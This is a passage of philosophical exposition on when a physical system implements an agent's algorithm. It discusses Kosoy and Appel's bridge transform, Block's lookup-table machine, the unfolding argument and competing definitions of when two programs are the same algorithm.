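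The agent also has to keep its hypotheses separate. Suppose it gives even odds to two hypotheses, that a lamp is lit only when the output is 1 and that it is lit only when the output is 0. The program is running under either hypothesis. But if the agent mixes the hypotheses before applying the transform, the lamp is equally likely to be lit for either output, and the program need not be running. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and then mix the results.

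### Finding the agent's inputs

An agent's source code, G, takes a history of observations and actions as input and returns the next action. Kosoy and Appel treat G with each possible input history as a separate program. To find out what it would observe in a hypothetical world, the agent checks which of these programs are running there.

Kosoy illustrated this for Filan with an agent that sees a red or a green room and lifts its left or right hand. Its responses form one of four lists, LL, LR, RL or RR, where the first letter is the response to red and the second the response to green. Suppose that in one world a robot stands in a red room and lifts the hand G chooses on seeing red, which is the left. The largest possible α is {LL, LR}. Both lists give L for red, so G is running with the input "red", but they differ for green, so G need not be running with the input "green". If the agent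 is in this world, it should expect to see red.

If a second robot in a green room also follows G, the physical state depends on both responses, and the code is running with both inputs. If a dummy in a red room always has its left hand up, α can contain all four lists, and the agent need not exist in that world. The agent does not need a separate bridge hypothesis about cameras or pixels in any of these worlds.

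Longer histories need an extra rule, because someone could run the code with false memories. For the agent to count the history "red, left, green" as real, G must also have run on "red" and output "left". Kosoy compares this to an unbroken chain of memories. Sleep doesn't break the chain, because the list of observations and actions continues where it stopped.

The theory doesn't count copies, so it treats G running once with the input "red" the same as G running eighty times. Kosoy argues that the number of copies has no clear definition anyway. Two servers in separate rooms may seem to be two copies, but it is less clear how many copies run on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires.

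### Contrived labels and idle machinery

This test handles some of the examples that caused trouble for mapping-based tests. Suppose someone claims that a clock runs the agent's program, and labels the clock's third position with the program's output. If the output had been different, the label would have changed, but the clock would still have been in its third position. The clock's position doesn't depend on the output, so the clock need not be running the program.

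The test also gives a better answer about the metal plates in Maudlin's Olympia. The plates block machinery that never moves, so adding or removing them doesn't change how Olympia's history depends on the program's output. To tell whether the history depends on that output at all, we still need to know why the arm fills one trough and drains another. The arm's movements depend on the output if its builder set it by calculating the program's run, but not if the hypothesis just lists the movements.

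### Why the agent can never prefer less computation

Kosoy and Appel's transform never rules out that every program is running. Take any pair (y, x) that Θ allows, and let α contain only y. If we replace y with a different list, we discard the case, so the triple (y, {y}, x) always passes. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to a simple quantum agent, notes that the highest probability that the agent has any given experience is therefore always 1. It is more informative to ask for the highest probability that the agent does not have it.

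Kosoy defends this feature by arguing that any description of the world may leave something out. A description in terms of tennis balls omits bacteria, and one in terms of quantum fields might omit something even smaller. A more detailed description could reveal more programs, so the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't.

This restricts what the agent can want. Let L(y, α) be its loss when y is the correct list and α is the set of lists left open. The monotonicity principle is that

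if α ⊆ α′, then L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′)

A smaller α means more computation is running, so extra computation can never increase the loss. An agent given a different loss function would still act as if its losses followed this rule.

For example, suppose a factory is about to run a program that simulates someone in pain, and the agent doesn't know the program's output. The agent assigns a loss of 10 to the program running and a loss of 1 to closing the factory. If it leaves the factory open, the program runs and the loss is 10. If it closes the factory, the transform still allows for the possibility that the program runs somewhere, so the worst-case loss is 11. The agent compares worst cases, so it leaves the factory open.

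The principle also implies that no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death, and the existence of another copy of itself never makes things worse. Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so this is a serious objection to the theory as a model of human preferences. Kosoy and Appel suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the theory may be wrong, or that we might have to accept the strange consequences.

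### The conservative transform

Ogren's 2025 conservative bridge transform, based on Kosoy's mathematics, removes the restriction. It starts with the original transform, now called the liberal one, and keeps only the assignments in which as little computation as possible is running, meaning those whose weight can't be moved to larger sets α. It then adds every assignment we can get from these by replacing the correct list with others in α, along with all mixtures and all smaller assignments.

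When the record is 0 whatever the output, the liberal transform allows {0}, {1} and {0, 1}, but the conservative one allows only {0, 1}. With the conservative transform, the agent can therefore conclude that the program isn't running. In the factory example, closing the factory gives a loss of 1 instead of 11, so the agent closes it.

The program still counts as running in the other two cases, when the record always equals the output and when the agent is certain of the output. If the agent already knew what the factory's program would output, it would still have no reason to close the factory.

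The conservative transform also lacks a useful property of the liberal one, which is that an agent that learns more can only narrow down what is running. Suppose an agent using the conservative transform believes that the record is 0 whatever the output, and so concludes that the program isn't running. If it then learns that the output is 1, the program counts as running, even though nothing physical in the hypothesis has changed.

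Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. If the agent's description of the world is too coarse, the agent might also conclude that a program isn't running when it is. For example, if Φ contains only the weather, a program running on a computer in a basement will seem absent. This is less of a problem for an agent that compares complete hypotheses about the world, because they leave nothing out.

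### What the agent must already believe

An agent needs a test whose answer depends only on the world and the algorithm, but this test's answer also depends on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that if an agent has learned a program's output, its memory is a physical record of that output, so the world does depend on it. This reply works for a world that contains the agent, but not for the other worlds the agent considers. For example, an agent certain that 2 + 2 = 4 would find that even an empty universe is running the sum.

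The problem gets worse when the agent knows its own responses. If its whole algorithm is the even-odd table, it can easily work out what it would do with any sequence of inputs. Its code would then count as running with every input in every world, and the agent could learn nothing from what it observes. To avoid this, it has to ignore what it knows about its own outputs and start out completely uncertain about them. But then it needs beliefs about what the world would be like if its code gave an output that the code can't give.

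This test also leaves it unclear where the link between the program and the physical world comes from. A world hypothesis made up of a law and an initial state doesn't mention G. Suppose it describes a laptop with one light, and let S be a program that applies the law step by step and reports whether the light is on at noon. If the agent has proved that S and G(red) have the same output, they have the same output in every list it allows. The light then depends on G(red), so by this test the agent's code is running. If the agent hasn't proved this, it also allows lists in which S and G(red) differ, and the test need not count G(red) as running, even though the laptop and its law haven't changed. The agent may need one of the earlier tests for implementation to establish that the laptop's behaviour matches its own code.

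Kosoy told Filan that the agent can start with many hypotheses, some linking programs to physical states in different ways and others not linking them at all. Experience and a preference for simplicity would then favour some over others. But this means a link can simply be part of a hypothesis. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, a certain pebble is white if G(red) is "left" and black if it is "right". Under that hypothesis, G(red) is running by definition. Θ contains only weights on pairs, so it can't distinguish a laptop that computes the output from a pebble that happens to match it.

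Favouring simpler hypotheses does make such links less likely. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe G. The hypothesis "the pebble is white" is much shorter than one that includes all of G. But if the colours of 20,000 pebbles matched G's responses to 20,000 different inputs, and no shorter rule predicted them, a hypothesis that included G would be shorter than a list of the colours. It would then be reasonable to believe that the pebbles depend on G somehow, but it would still be odd to say that they run G unless some process also produced their colours.

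Predictions raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a psychologist proves that the agent would lift its left hand in a red room, and writes "left" on a card without running the agent's code. The word on the card depends on G(red), so the test counts the agent as existing in that world and seeing red. Someone who thinks that an agent exists wherever anything depends on its choices may accept this. But if running an algorithm means carrying out its steps, the test wrongly counts a prediction of the agent as the agent itself. Similarly, for a simpler computation, the test counts sixty-three tiles in seven rows of nine as running "7 × 9", because the number of tiles depends on the product.

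### What is still unproved

Kosoy and Appel showed that their theory agrees with ordinary models of agents in a basic case. They took a model in which the agent and its environment are separate, left the agent's policy completely uncertain, and converted the model into a joint belief. If the agent can't simulate itself in situations that never happen, each policy has the same expected loss as in the original model.

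The agreement with quantum mechanics is less exact. The agent in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* records its observations on a memory tape. Its beliefs include the usual quantum probabilities for each separate measurement, but leave the correlations between measurements open. The highest probability that the agent doesn't make an observation is close to 1 if the observation is very unlikely under quantum mechanics, and close to 0 if it is very likely. For observations in between, this figure can differ from the quantum probability of not making the observation.

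Kosoy had expected the theory to imply a single world with one copy of the agent, except in unusual experiments that the agent performs on itself. The quantum study gives a counterexample to the claim that only one copy ever exists, and describes the result as a form of the many-worlds interpretation. The claim may still hold in the limit of very many possible actions for the agent.

Kosoy and Appel hoped to prove that an agent using the theory would learn to act well. When Kosoy spoke to Filan, they hadn't proved any limits on the agent's losses, although she expected simple ones to be possible if the agent could find out which world it was in through an experiment that lost it little. In 2025, Ogren still considered the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap.

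Nobody has shown that either transform is the only reasonable one. Kosoy and Appel justify theirs mainly by its mathematical properties. The quantum study questions the use of every function s from Γ to Γ, because this takes no account of the fact that each element of Γ is a list of outputs for separate programs.

Kosoy and Appel's published results also cover only finite sets, and in continuous physics the test is sensitive to arbitrarily small differences. Suppose an output of 0 leaves a wire at exactly 0 volts and an output of 1 leaves it at a slightly higher voltage. The program counts as running however small that difference is, but it need not if the difference is exactly zero. This makes it difficult to use the test to locate a program in a world. A rock beside a laptop would be very slightly warmer or cooler depending on what the laptop calculated, so if Φ describes only the rock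 and records its temperature exactly, the rock counts as running the program too.

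## Does the same input-output behaviour make it the same algorithm?

On the behavioural criterion, a system runs an agent's algorithm if it would give the same outputs as the algorithm for every possible series of inputs. The structural criterion also requires the system's internal parts to produce those outputs by going through the algorithm's steps.

The answers differ even for very simple tasks. The even-odd automaton outputs 1 whenever it has received an odd number of 1s, and it needs to remember only one bit. Another program might keep a full count of the 1s and divide it by two after each input to find the remainder. A third might store every input in a list and cross out the 1s in pairs. On the behavioural answer, all three are the same algorithm, but a programmer would call them different algorithms because they store different things and need different amounts of memory.

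### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a well-known argument that internal structure matters as well as behaviour. Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations for an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After each new sentence from the person, it repeats the search using everything typed so far. Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board.

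We can calculate how large such a table must be for a machine that receives one bit at a time and replies with one bit. There are two possible first inputs, four series of two inputs and eight series of three. To cover every series of up to n inputs, the table needs

2 + 4 + … + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 2

replies. The number grows quickly:

| Longest series of inputs | Replies in the table |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14 |
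| 10 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10^30 |
| 300 | about 4 × 10^90 |

At one input per second, a series reaches 300 inputs in five minutes, and a table for a series that long needs far more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80). The even-odd automaton needs four lines however long the series is.

Block considers the objection that his machine is impossibly large. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, with 10^15 meaningful choices for each, there are 10^1500 conversations. He replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, and that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe. As with Chalmers's ever-growing records, an agent can't dismiss the machine, because some of its world hypotheses may allow such matter. The table for an agent that receives only ten bits in its life would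 fit in a booklet.

A finite table eventually runs out of replies. Chalmers notes that whether the table implements an automaton therefore depends on whether we let transitions fail at that point, but he asks whether a human, whose lifetime is also finite, is any different. Block similarly points out that nobody could converse for five hundred years.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block also discusses a proposal to define intelligence as the ability to give sensible replies without an exponentially growing search, but answers that this gives up the behavioural view because it places a condition on what happens inside the machine. The same is true of a definition of an agent that excludes lookup tables by limiting their size.

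Block accepts that an intelligent system could work differently from people. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing can't produce intelligence. He suspects that one of these is calculating the paths of all the particles in a person's body to predict what the person will do.

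An agent looking for its own algorithm is asking a narrower question than Block's, and its answers may differ from his. The Martians' algorithms might be nothing like the agent's. But if a computer simulated every particle in the agent's laptop, the simulated registers would depend on one another as the real ones do. Under a suitable mapping, the computer would go through the steps of the agent's algorithm, so on the structural answer the agent might count it as running that algorithm.

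### Merging states that make no difference

Chalmers gives an argument that leads from finite-state automata back to behaviour. It uses minimization, a standard method for reducing an automaton to the smallest one with the same outputs. Minimization merges two states if no series of inputs would lead to different outputs from them.

The lamp with the four-position wheel is an easy example.

1. Group the positions by what the bulb does. Positions one and three are dark, and positions two and four are lit.
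2. Check whether any input sends two members of a group to different groups. A press takes positions one and three to lit positions, and takes positions two and four to dark ones. Without a press, the wheel stays where it is.
3. No group has to be split, so merge the positions in each group. The result is the two-state automaton that an ordinary switch implements.

Any two finite-state automata that give the same outputs for all inputs reduce to the same smallest automaton. Chalmers combines this with a plausible principle about minds. A system's mental properties come from the simpler of two automata, according to this principle, if the system implements both, the more detailed one implements the simpler one, and either would be enough to produce the system's behaviour. The extra structure in the detailed automaton is then irrelevant.

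If mental properties come from finite-state automata, then any two systems with the same behaviour have the same mental properties, and functionalism is no different from behaviourism. Chalmers concludes that we must reject either the principle or finite-state automata as a basis for minds. His combinatorial-state automata are a way to do the latter.

The prime-tester that always outputs 0 shows why the principle is doubtful for algorithms. Because its output never varies, all its states merge into one, with the rule "whatever the input, output 0". The principle makes its divisions irrelevant detail, yet they are the only thing that makes it a prime-tester.

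Minimization does have an advantage for the agent, because the smallest automaton doesn't depend on how anyone labels a system's internal states. Kanai and Ma had already used this idea to define functional states. They treat two states as the same if they produce the same outputs for every possible future series of inputs, so fixing the inputs and outputs leaves an observer no further choices. Even an infinite lookup table for the even-odd task reduces to two states, one for every series with an even number of 1s and one for every series with an odd number. Kanai and Ma consider the definition coherent but incomplete as an account of what matters for consciousness, partly because it doesn't distinguish such a table from other systems.

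### Unfolding a loop

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) defends a behavioural approach to consciousness and criticizes theories that identify consciousness with a causal structure, such as integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory. On both theories, a network can be conscious only if its signals loop back, which rules out feedforward networks, where signals travel only one way.

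The even-odd automaton contains a loop, because its memory cell's next value depends on its current value. To unfold it for three inputs, u1, u2 and u3, we use a separate part for each step:

p1 = u1

p2 = p1 XOR u2

p3 = p2 XOR u3

The outputs p1, p2 and p3 are the same as the automaton's, but no signal returns to an earlier part. Doerig and colleagues rely on theorems showing that feedforward and recurrent neural networks can both approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) mentions another method, Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, which splits an automaton into a chain of simpler ones, each of which affects only those after it.

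The argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which in turn rely on people's reports.
2. For every recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
4. We can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that link is what we want to explain.

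Suppose surgeons replace the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that has the same inputs and outputs. The person still enjoys the sound of rain, or at least still reports enjoying it. Doerig and colleagues conclude that a theory based on causal structure is false if it accepts that feedforward systems can be conscious, and unscientific if it doesn't.

The blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a reply by defenders of integrated information theory. They think it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human brain when we compare a person with an unknown system, and they accuse their critics of assuming behaviourism and functionalism from the start. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that the theory separates consciousness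 from everything measurable, so we couldn't trust reports of experience, even though the theory's own axioms rest on them.

The argument may also count against theories that Doerig and colleagues want to keep. They exempt global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes at once, because a feedforward network can also make information available this way. But a lookup table could give the same reports without making information available to any other process. If experimenters may not look inside, they can't confirm that this function matters either.

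Unlike the experimenters, the agent can distinguish a loop from an unfolded circuit, because a complete world hypothesis describes the inside of every system. The agent still has to decide whether the difference matters.

Kanai and Ma think two systems with the same input-output behaviour can differ in ways that matter for consciousness. They compare a machine that has registers x and y to an unfolded version of it. In the original, holding register y at 0 changes what happens at every later tick. The unfolded circuit has a different part in place of y for each tick, so all those parts would have to be held at 0 to get the same effect. Kanai and Ma conclude that the two systems have different structures despite their identical outputs. A lookup table differs even more, because it needn't have any part that corresponds to y.

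This comparison depends on treating a hold that lasts many ticks as one intervention. If a causal model has a separate variable for each tick, the loop and the unfolded circuit have the same variables and functions, and forcing y to 0 only at tick 3 affects both in the same way. So the unfolded circuit seems to follow the same steps until it runs out of parts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) similarly distinguishes an algorithm from the hardware's causal structure, which is a less abstract description. Recurrent processing theory could be about either. An agent looking for its algorithm could accept the unfolded circuit and still reject the lookup table.

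### What the agent wants to know

An agent may want to find itself in a world because it has to choose an action. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that an agent should consider what would happen if its decision function gave each possible output, changing everything that depends on the output and holding everything else fixed. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains that several implementations of one function give the same result for logical reasons, not because one causes another. On this view, an agent deciding whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself also controls the copy's choice.

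Two systems can match without being linked. *Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that are both pink by coincidence. If someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Likewise, a lookup table could have the same input-output behaviour as an agent by luck, but the agent's choice would make no difference to the table's output.

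Two systems can also be linked when their outputs differ. Commenters on *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critical blog post, discussed two calculators that are identical except that one reverses the sign of every answer. One commenter suggested that they run the same algorithm, because knowing one calculator's answer helps you work out the other's. An agent doesn't need to decide whether they do, as long as it takes the reversal into account.

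The post's main objection is that there may be no fact about such links, because there may be no fact about what a merely similar program would have done if the first program had given an output that it mathematically can't give. A commenter replied with an easier case, in which two copies of an agent run in programming languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. The agent can assume that its own program cooperates and then prove that the other copy does too. For programs that are only roughly alike, there may be no such proof.

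An agent may also want to know where its percepts and memories occur, so that it can predict what it will see next. It may not be able to work this out from its inputs alone, because it can also remember the results of its own calculations. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) define an agent inside a world such as the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. Some cells carry the agent's inputs, some its outputs and others its internal state, and the definition includes a rule for how the internal state changes. An agent defined in this way can look for the cells that hold its memories, which a definition based only on outputs doesn't identify.

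### Three machines on one farm

These two purposes can pick out different systems in the same world. Suppose the agent's code, G, watches a light that shows red or green once an hour. After each light, G calculates and stores a rainfall forecast, then opens or closes a valve. A farm has three machines, each with its own light and valve:

- The main laptop runs G.
- The table machine looks up its answers. Its table has 14 entries, one for every series of up to three lights. The engineers found G's answers by a mathematical shortcut, without running G or calculating any forecasts.
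- The spare laptop runs G too, but a technician has disabled the instruction that controls the valve, so the valve stays closed.

All three machines have detected a red light and then a green one. Both laptops have stored a forecast of 40 mm, and every valve is closed. The third light will be red for the main laptop and the table machine, and green for the spare laptop.

| Machine | Does its valve depend on G's output? | Does it store the forecast? | Third light |
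|---|---|---|---|
| Main laptop | Yes | Yes | Red |
| Table machine | Yes | No | Red |
| Spare laptop | No | Yes | Green |

After the third light, the harvest is 1 tonne if all the valves are closed, 3 tonnes if one is open, and 0 tonnes if two are open, because the reservoir runs dry. Suppose the agent is planning what to do after red, green and red, and looks only for machines that go through the same internal steps as it does. It doesn't find the table machine, so it might assume that machine's valve will stay closed and open its own to get 3 tonnes. The table machine then gives the same answer and opens its valve too, so the harvest fails. If the agent instead treats both valves as one choice, it compares 0 tonnes with 1 tonne and keeps both closed.

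The agent should instead predict the third light by looking for machines that contain its memory of the forecast. These are the two laptops, so the light could be red or green. If the agent considered only the machines with the same outputs as G, the main laptop and the table machine, it would be certain of red and would be wrong if it were on the spare laptop.

The spare laptop fails any test that covers the whole of G, because one instruction no longer works. To include the laptop, the agent has to require only the part of G that produced its present memories. If the engineers had filled in the table by running G, those runs would have contained the agent's memories too.

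The agent can't rule out being the table machine by claiming that it is calculating a forecast, because the table machine could print the same claim, just as Olympia could write the same words about plates in both worlds. A commenter on the blog post makes a similar point about an agent that claims to know it isn't a simulation. If the agent could tell whether it was a simulation, the difference would affect its decisions, and the simulation would no longer predict them well. The agent doesn't need to know which machine it is to choose what to do with the valve, because the same choice determines both valves.

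A combinatorial-state automaton with a separate component for the forecast gives a structural answer, and it excludes the table machine because no region of that machine stores a forecast. How much structure it requires depends on how finely we divide G. An automaton with only one component is just a finite-state automaton, so the arguments for a behavioural answer apply again. If there are many components, each tied to a fixed region, the automaton would exclude even G unfolded into a circuit, where each value moves to a new part at every tick. A version flexible enough to allow virtual memory would probably allow the unfolded circuit too.

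The bridge transform is closer to the behavioural answer, although it tests for dependence on G's output rather than a match on every input. If the agent's hypothesis links the table's entries to G's outputs, the transform counts both the main laptop and the table machine as running G. It need not count the spare laptop, where the valve stays closed whatever G outputs. This is the right result for choosing what to do with the valve.

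The transform does worse at predicting percepts. All 14 entries in the table depend on G's outputs, so G counts as running on all 14 series of lights, including ones that never occurred. The requirement of an unbroken chain of memories doesn't help, because the table also covers the shorter series. An agent that had seen three green lights would therefore find its experience in this world, although no machine there has received that series as input. Adding the forecast calculation to the transform's list of programs would let the agent find the memory in the spare laptop, but a printed copy of the forecast would then count too, like the psychologist's card.

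## At what level of description should an agent's algorithm be specified?

Every test for implementation compares a physical system with a computation that someone has already specified. The same machine fits many specifications at once, because we can describe what it does in more or less detail. Suppose a laptop finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. For 18 and 48, the answer is 6. We can describe the laptop's program at several levels:

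| Level | What the description specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 18 and 48 give 6, and so on for every pair | How to find the answer |
| Algorithm | Divide the larger number by the smaller, keep the smaller number and the remainder, and repeat until nothing remains | The programming language |
| Source code | The text of a program in one language | The processor's instructions |
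| Machine code | Instructions for one family of processors | The circuits that carry them out |
| Logic gates | The connections among the circuits' gates | Voltages and materials |

All five descriptions of the laptop are true, so an agent can't find the right level by studying the laptop more closely. The agent has to decide which of these descriptions another system must share to count as running the agent's algorithm.

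A description that is too detailed excludes true copies. Suppose the agent specifies itself by its machine code, which works on only one family of processors. A tablet with a different processor could run the same source code on the same inputs and store the same memories, but the agent wouldn't count the tablet's program as a copy of itself. The agent would then be certain, before seeing any evidence, that it was running on that family of processors or on a machine emulating one.

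A description that is too coarse also fits systems that merely resemble the agent. If the specification is only "finds a common divisor", a program that always answers 1 satisfies it, since 1 divides every integer. A specification at the function level, which fixes the output for each input, excludes that program but still allows lookup tables that share none of the agent's internal steps.

### When are two programs the same algorithm?

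The algorithm level seems a reasonable compromise, because it ignores the processor but not the method. To use it, the agent needs to know when two programs follow the same algorithm. Euclid's method for greatest common divisors has several versions, which go through different pairs of numbers before they give 6:

| Version | Pairs of numbers |
|---|---|
| Division | (18, 48), (12, 18), (6, 12) |
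| Subtraction | (18, 48), (18, 30), (18, 12), (6, 12), (6, 6) |
| Nearest multiple | (18, 48), (6, 18) |

The last version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. For 48, the nearest multiple of 18 is 54, which is 6 away.

In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) point out that people use the name "Euclidean algorithm" for both a version that uses division and one that uses subtraction. Euclid used subtraction, but most people give the division version when asked what the algorithm is. The two versions differ in practice, since the subtraction version is slower but a child who hasn't learned division can carry it out. Suppose an agent's algorithm is the division version, and the only machine in a hypothetical world runs the subtraction version. Whether the agent exists in that world depends on whether the two versions are the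 same algorithm.

A lower-level description can remove a distinction between algorithms as well as add one. If a Turing machine writes each number as a row of marks, the natural way to divide is to take marks away repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions become the same program.

In *What Is an Algorithm?*, Moschovakis (2000) argues against identifying an algorithm with any particular machine. His main example is mergesort, which sorts a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half in the same way, and merging the results. Different machines can sort the left half first, the right half first, or both at once, and mergesort does not require any particular order. Calling these machines equivalent because they all implement mergesort assumes that we already know what mergesort is.

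Moschovakis therefore takes an algorithm to be a set of recursive equations, which for mergesort define the sorted list in terms of its sorted halves. Machines implement these equations. The equations are enough to prove that mergesort sorts eight items with at most 24 comparisons, whichever half is sorted first. The equations are always written in terms of some given operations, so an agent that specified its algorithm this way would have to decide which operations count as basic. For example, if subtraction is basic and division isn't, the method of finding a remainder becomes part of the algorithm.

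For Moschovakis, two sets of equations define the same algorithm if we can turn one into the other by reordering the equations and replacing their values with exact counterparts. He admits that this relation draws very fine distinctions. For example, a program that needs g(x) + g(x) can compute g(x) twice, or compute it once and add the result to itself. His relation treats these as different algorithms, although compilers often replace the first with the second. An agent that used this relation could fail to recognize its own algorithm after a routine optimization.

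He also proposes that a machine implements an algorithm when the algorithm's abstract computations can be embedded in the machine's. This criterion covers programs that stop with an answer, but he found it hard to extend to programs with endless output, such as one that prints all the prime numbers. An agent that keeps acting resembles the second kind.

Moschovakis later acknowledged in *Elementary Recursive Algorithms* that there is still no generally accepted definition of an algorithm. The main alternative to his view, developed by Yuri Gurevich, treats algorithms as step-by-step processes. Börger and Schewe say in *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms* that Gurevich's theory of sequential algorithms doesn't cover recursive ones such as mergesort.

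Blass and colleagues doubt that any single relation can define when two programs express the same algorithm, partly because the answer depends on why someone is asking. Suppose one program turns x into a long text, and another reads that text. A combined program can store the whole text, which takes more memory, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it, which takes more time. Someone programming a tiny device would call these different algorithms, while someone with time and memory to spare might call the difference a detail. Gurevich and Huggins (1998) had drawn a similar conclusion ten years earlier in *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

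Even one person with one purpose may judge inconsistently whether two programs run the same algorithm. Quicksort picks an item, splits the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeats this within each group. Programmers often stop when a group has M items or fewer and finish with insertion sort, which puts items into their places one at a time. For a list of 100 items, M = 1 gives ordinary quicksort and M = 100 gives insertion sort. Increasing M by 1 hardly seems to create a new algorithm at any point between 1 and 100. But if every increase preserves the algorithm, quicksort and insertion sort are the same algorithm, which almost nobody believes.

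Blass and colleagues mention a form of set theory, due to Petr Vopěnka and others, in which one can chain such judgements only a "feasible" number of times. That avoids the contradiction, but an agent would still need to know how many steps are feasible.

These examples are good evidence against a universal relation between programs. An agent might not need such a relation, because it can write down a single precise program and ask which systems implement it, but it still has to decide what to include in that program. If the program includes M = 10, a machine with M = 11 doesn't count as running it, even if that machine receives the same inputs, stores the same memories and takes the same actions as one with M = 10.

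### One device that is two logic gates

Two descriptions can also conflict when neither is more detailed than the other. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a device with two inputs and one output. Each is a low voltage (1–3 volts), a medium one (3–5 volts) or a high one (6–10 volts):

| First input | Output if second is low | Output if second is medium | Output if second is high |
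|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| High | Medium | Medium | High |

If low counts as 0, and medium and high both count as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the device is an OR gate. If only high counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. The device makes the right transitions for every input under both groupings, so requiring strong conditionals doesn't rule out either grouping.

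The 5-volt circuit mentioned earlier can also count as either AND or OR, but switching between them requires exchanging the meanings of 0 and 1. In the three-range device, high means 1 and low means 0 under both readings, and only the medium range switches between 0 and 1. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers have treated two phenomena as one, one of which concerns how we group physical states.

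Shagrir published an example of this kind in 2001. *Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst 2016) describes it as a pair of gates that share their inputs. The first follows the same pattern as the device above. The second gives a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both are low, and a medium output otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the pair adds two one-digit binary numbers, with the first gate giving the carry and the second giving the right-hand digit. If medium also counts as 1, both gates are OR gates, so each outputs 1 if either input is 1.

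Shagrir uses such systems to challenge Chalmers's view that running the right automaton is enough for a mind. The two gates carry out both computations with the same parts and in the same events, whereas two programs on a laptop use different memory cells or take turns. If a brain were like the gates, its causal structure might support two very different automata without favouring either. Chalmers could accept two minds here, as he does for a computer running two suitable programs, but that is harder to believe when the same events have to serve both. Shagrir concludes that we can't identify the computation until we know the system's task, which determines what its states represent.

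Dewhurst replies that we can identify the device's computation without choosing a grouping. The device responds differently to three voltage ranges, so its computation is the processing of three kinds of digit. AND and OR are only interpretations of that computation. But this makes an adder with three voltage ranges computationally different from one with two, even if they use the same method. Dewhurst accepts this and distinguishes having the same computation from having the same algorithm. He also concedes that, taken to its extreme, his argument might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent, and he isn't sure how best to respond.

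Fresco and colleagues object that on Dewhurst's account, an AND gate that works between 0 and 10 volts and one that works between 50 and 100 volts don't compute the same function. Applied to agents, the account would again exclude true copies. They prefer to accept that what a device computes can be indeterminate. For example, a box that turns 1 volt and 2 volts into 3 volts adds if the voltages stand for ordinary numbers, but if they stand for base-10 logarithms, it multiplies 10 by 100 to get 1,000. They think that part of a neuron that helps locusts detect approaching objects is indeterminate in the same way.

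A scientist who claims that the neuron multiplies therefore needs evidence from outside the neuron, such as facts about neighbouring cells. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* makes a related point about a gate connected to sensors and an arm. Whether we would explain the arm's movement by OR or by AND depends on how the gate is connected.

The agent's question is less demanding than the scientist's, because the agent needs to know only whether a system runs the agent's algorithm, even if it runs others too. An agent whose algorithm is AND can therefore ignore the fact that the device is also an OR gate. But the device is an AND gate under two mappings, one in which only high counts as 1 and another in which only low does, since the output is low only when both inputs are low. If the first input is low and the second is high, the agent has received 0 and 1 under the first mapping,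 but 1 and 0 under the second. An ordinary AND gate with two ranges doesn't have this ambiguity, because swapping its labels makes it an OR gate.

Some functions, such as NOT, stay the same when we exchange 0 and 1 throughout: 0 still gives 1, and 1 still gives 0. Fresco and colleagues treat such functions as determinate because the device computes the same function under both labellings. But the agent still can't tell whether its input is 0 or 1, as with the lever and the bulb. Fresco and colleagues' formula implies that these functions make up a quarter of all functions of two bits, but only one in 65,536 functions of five bits. An agent with a complicated algorithm is therefore less likely to face a simple exchange of labels, although it might still face rival groupings.

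### Specifying a neural network

Campero and colleagues apply the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis to digital AI systems. The levels are the function a system computes, the method it uses and the physical machinery that carries out the method. Campero and colleagues note that people still dispute what makes two physical processes instances of the same method. Systems built on neural networks make the question harder, because their source code reveals little about how they behave.

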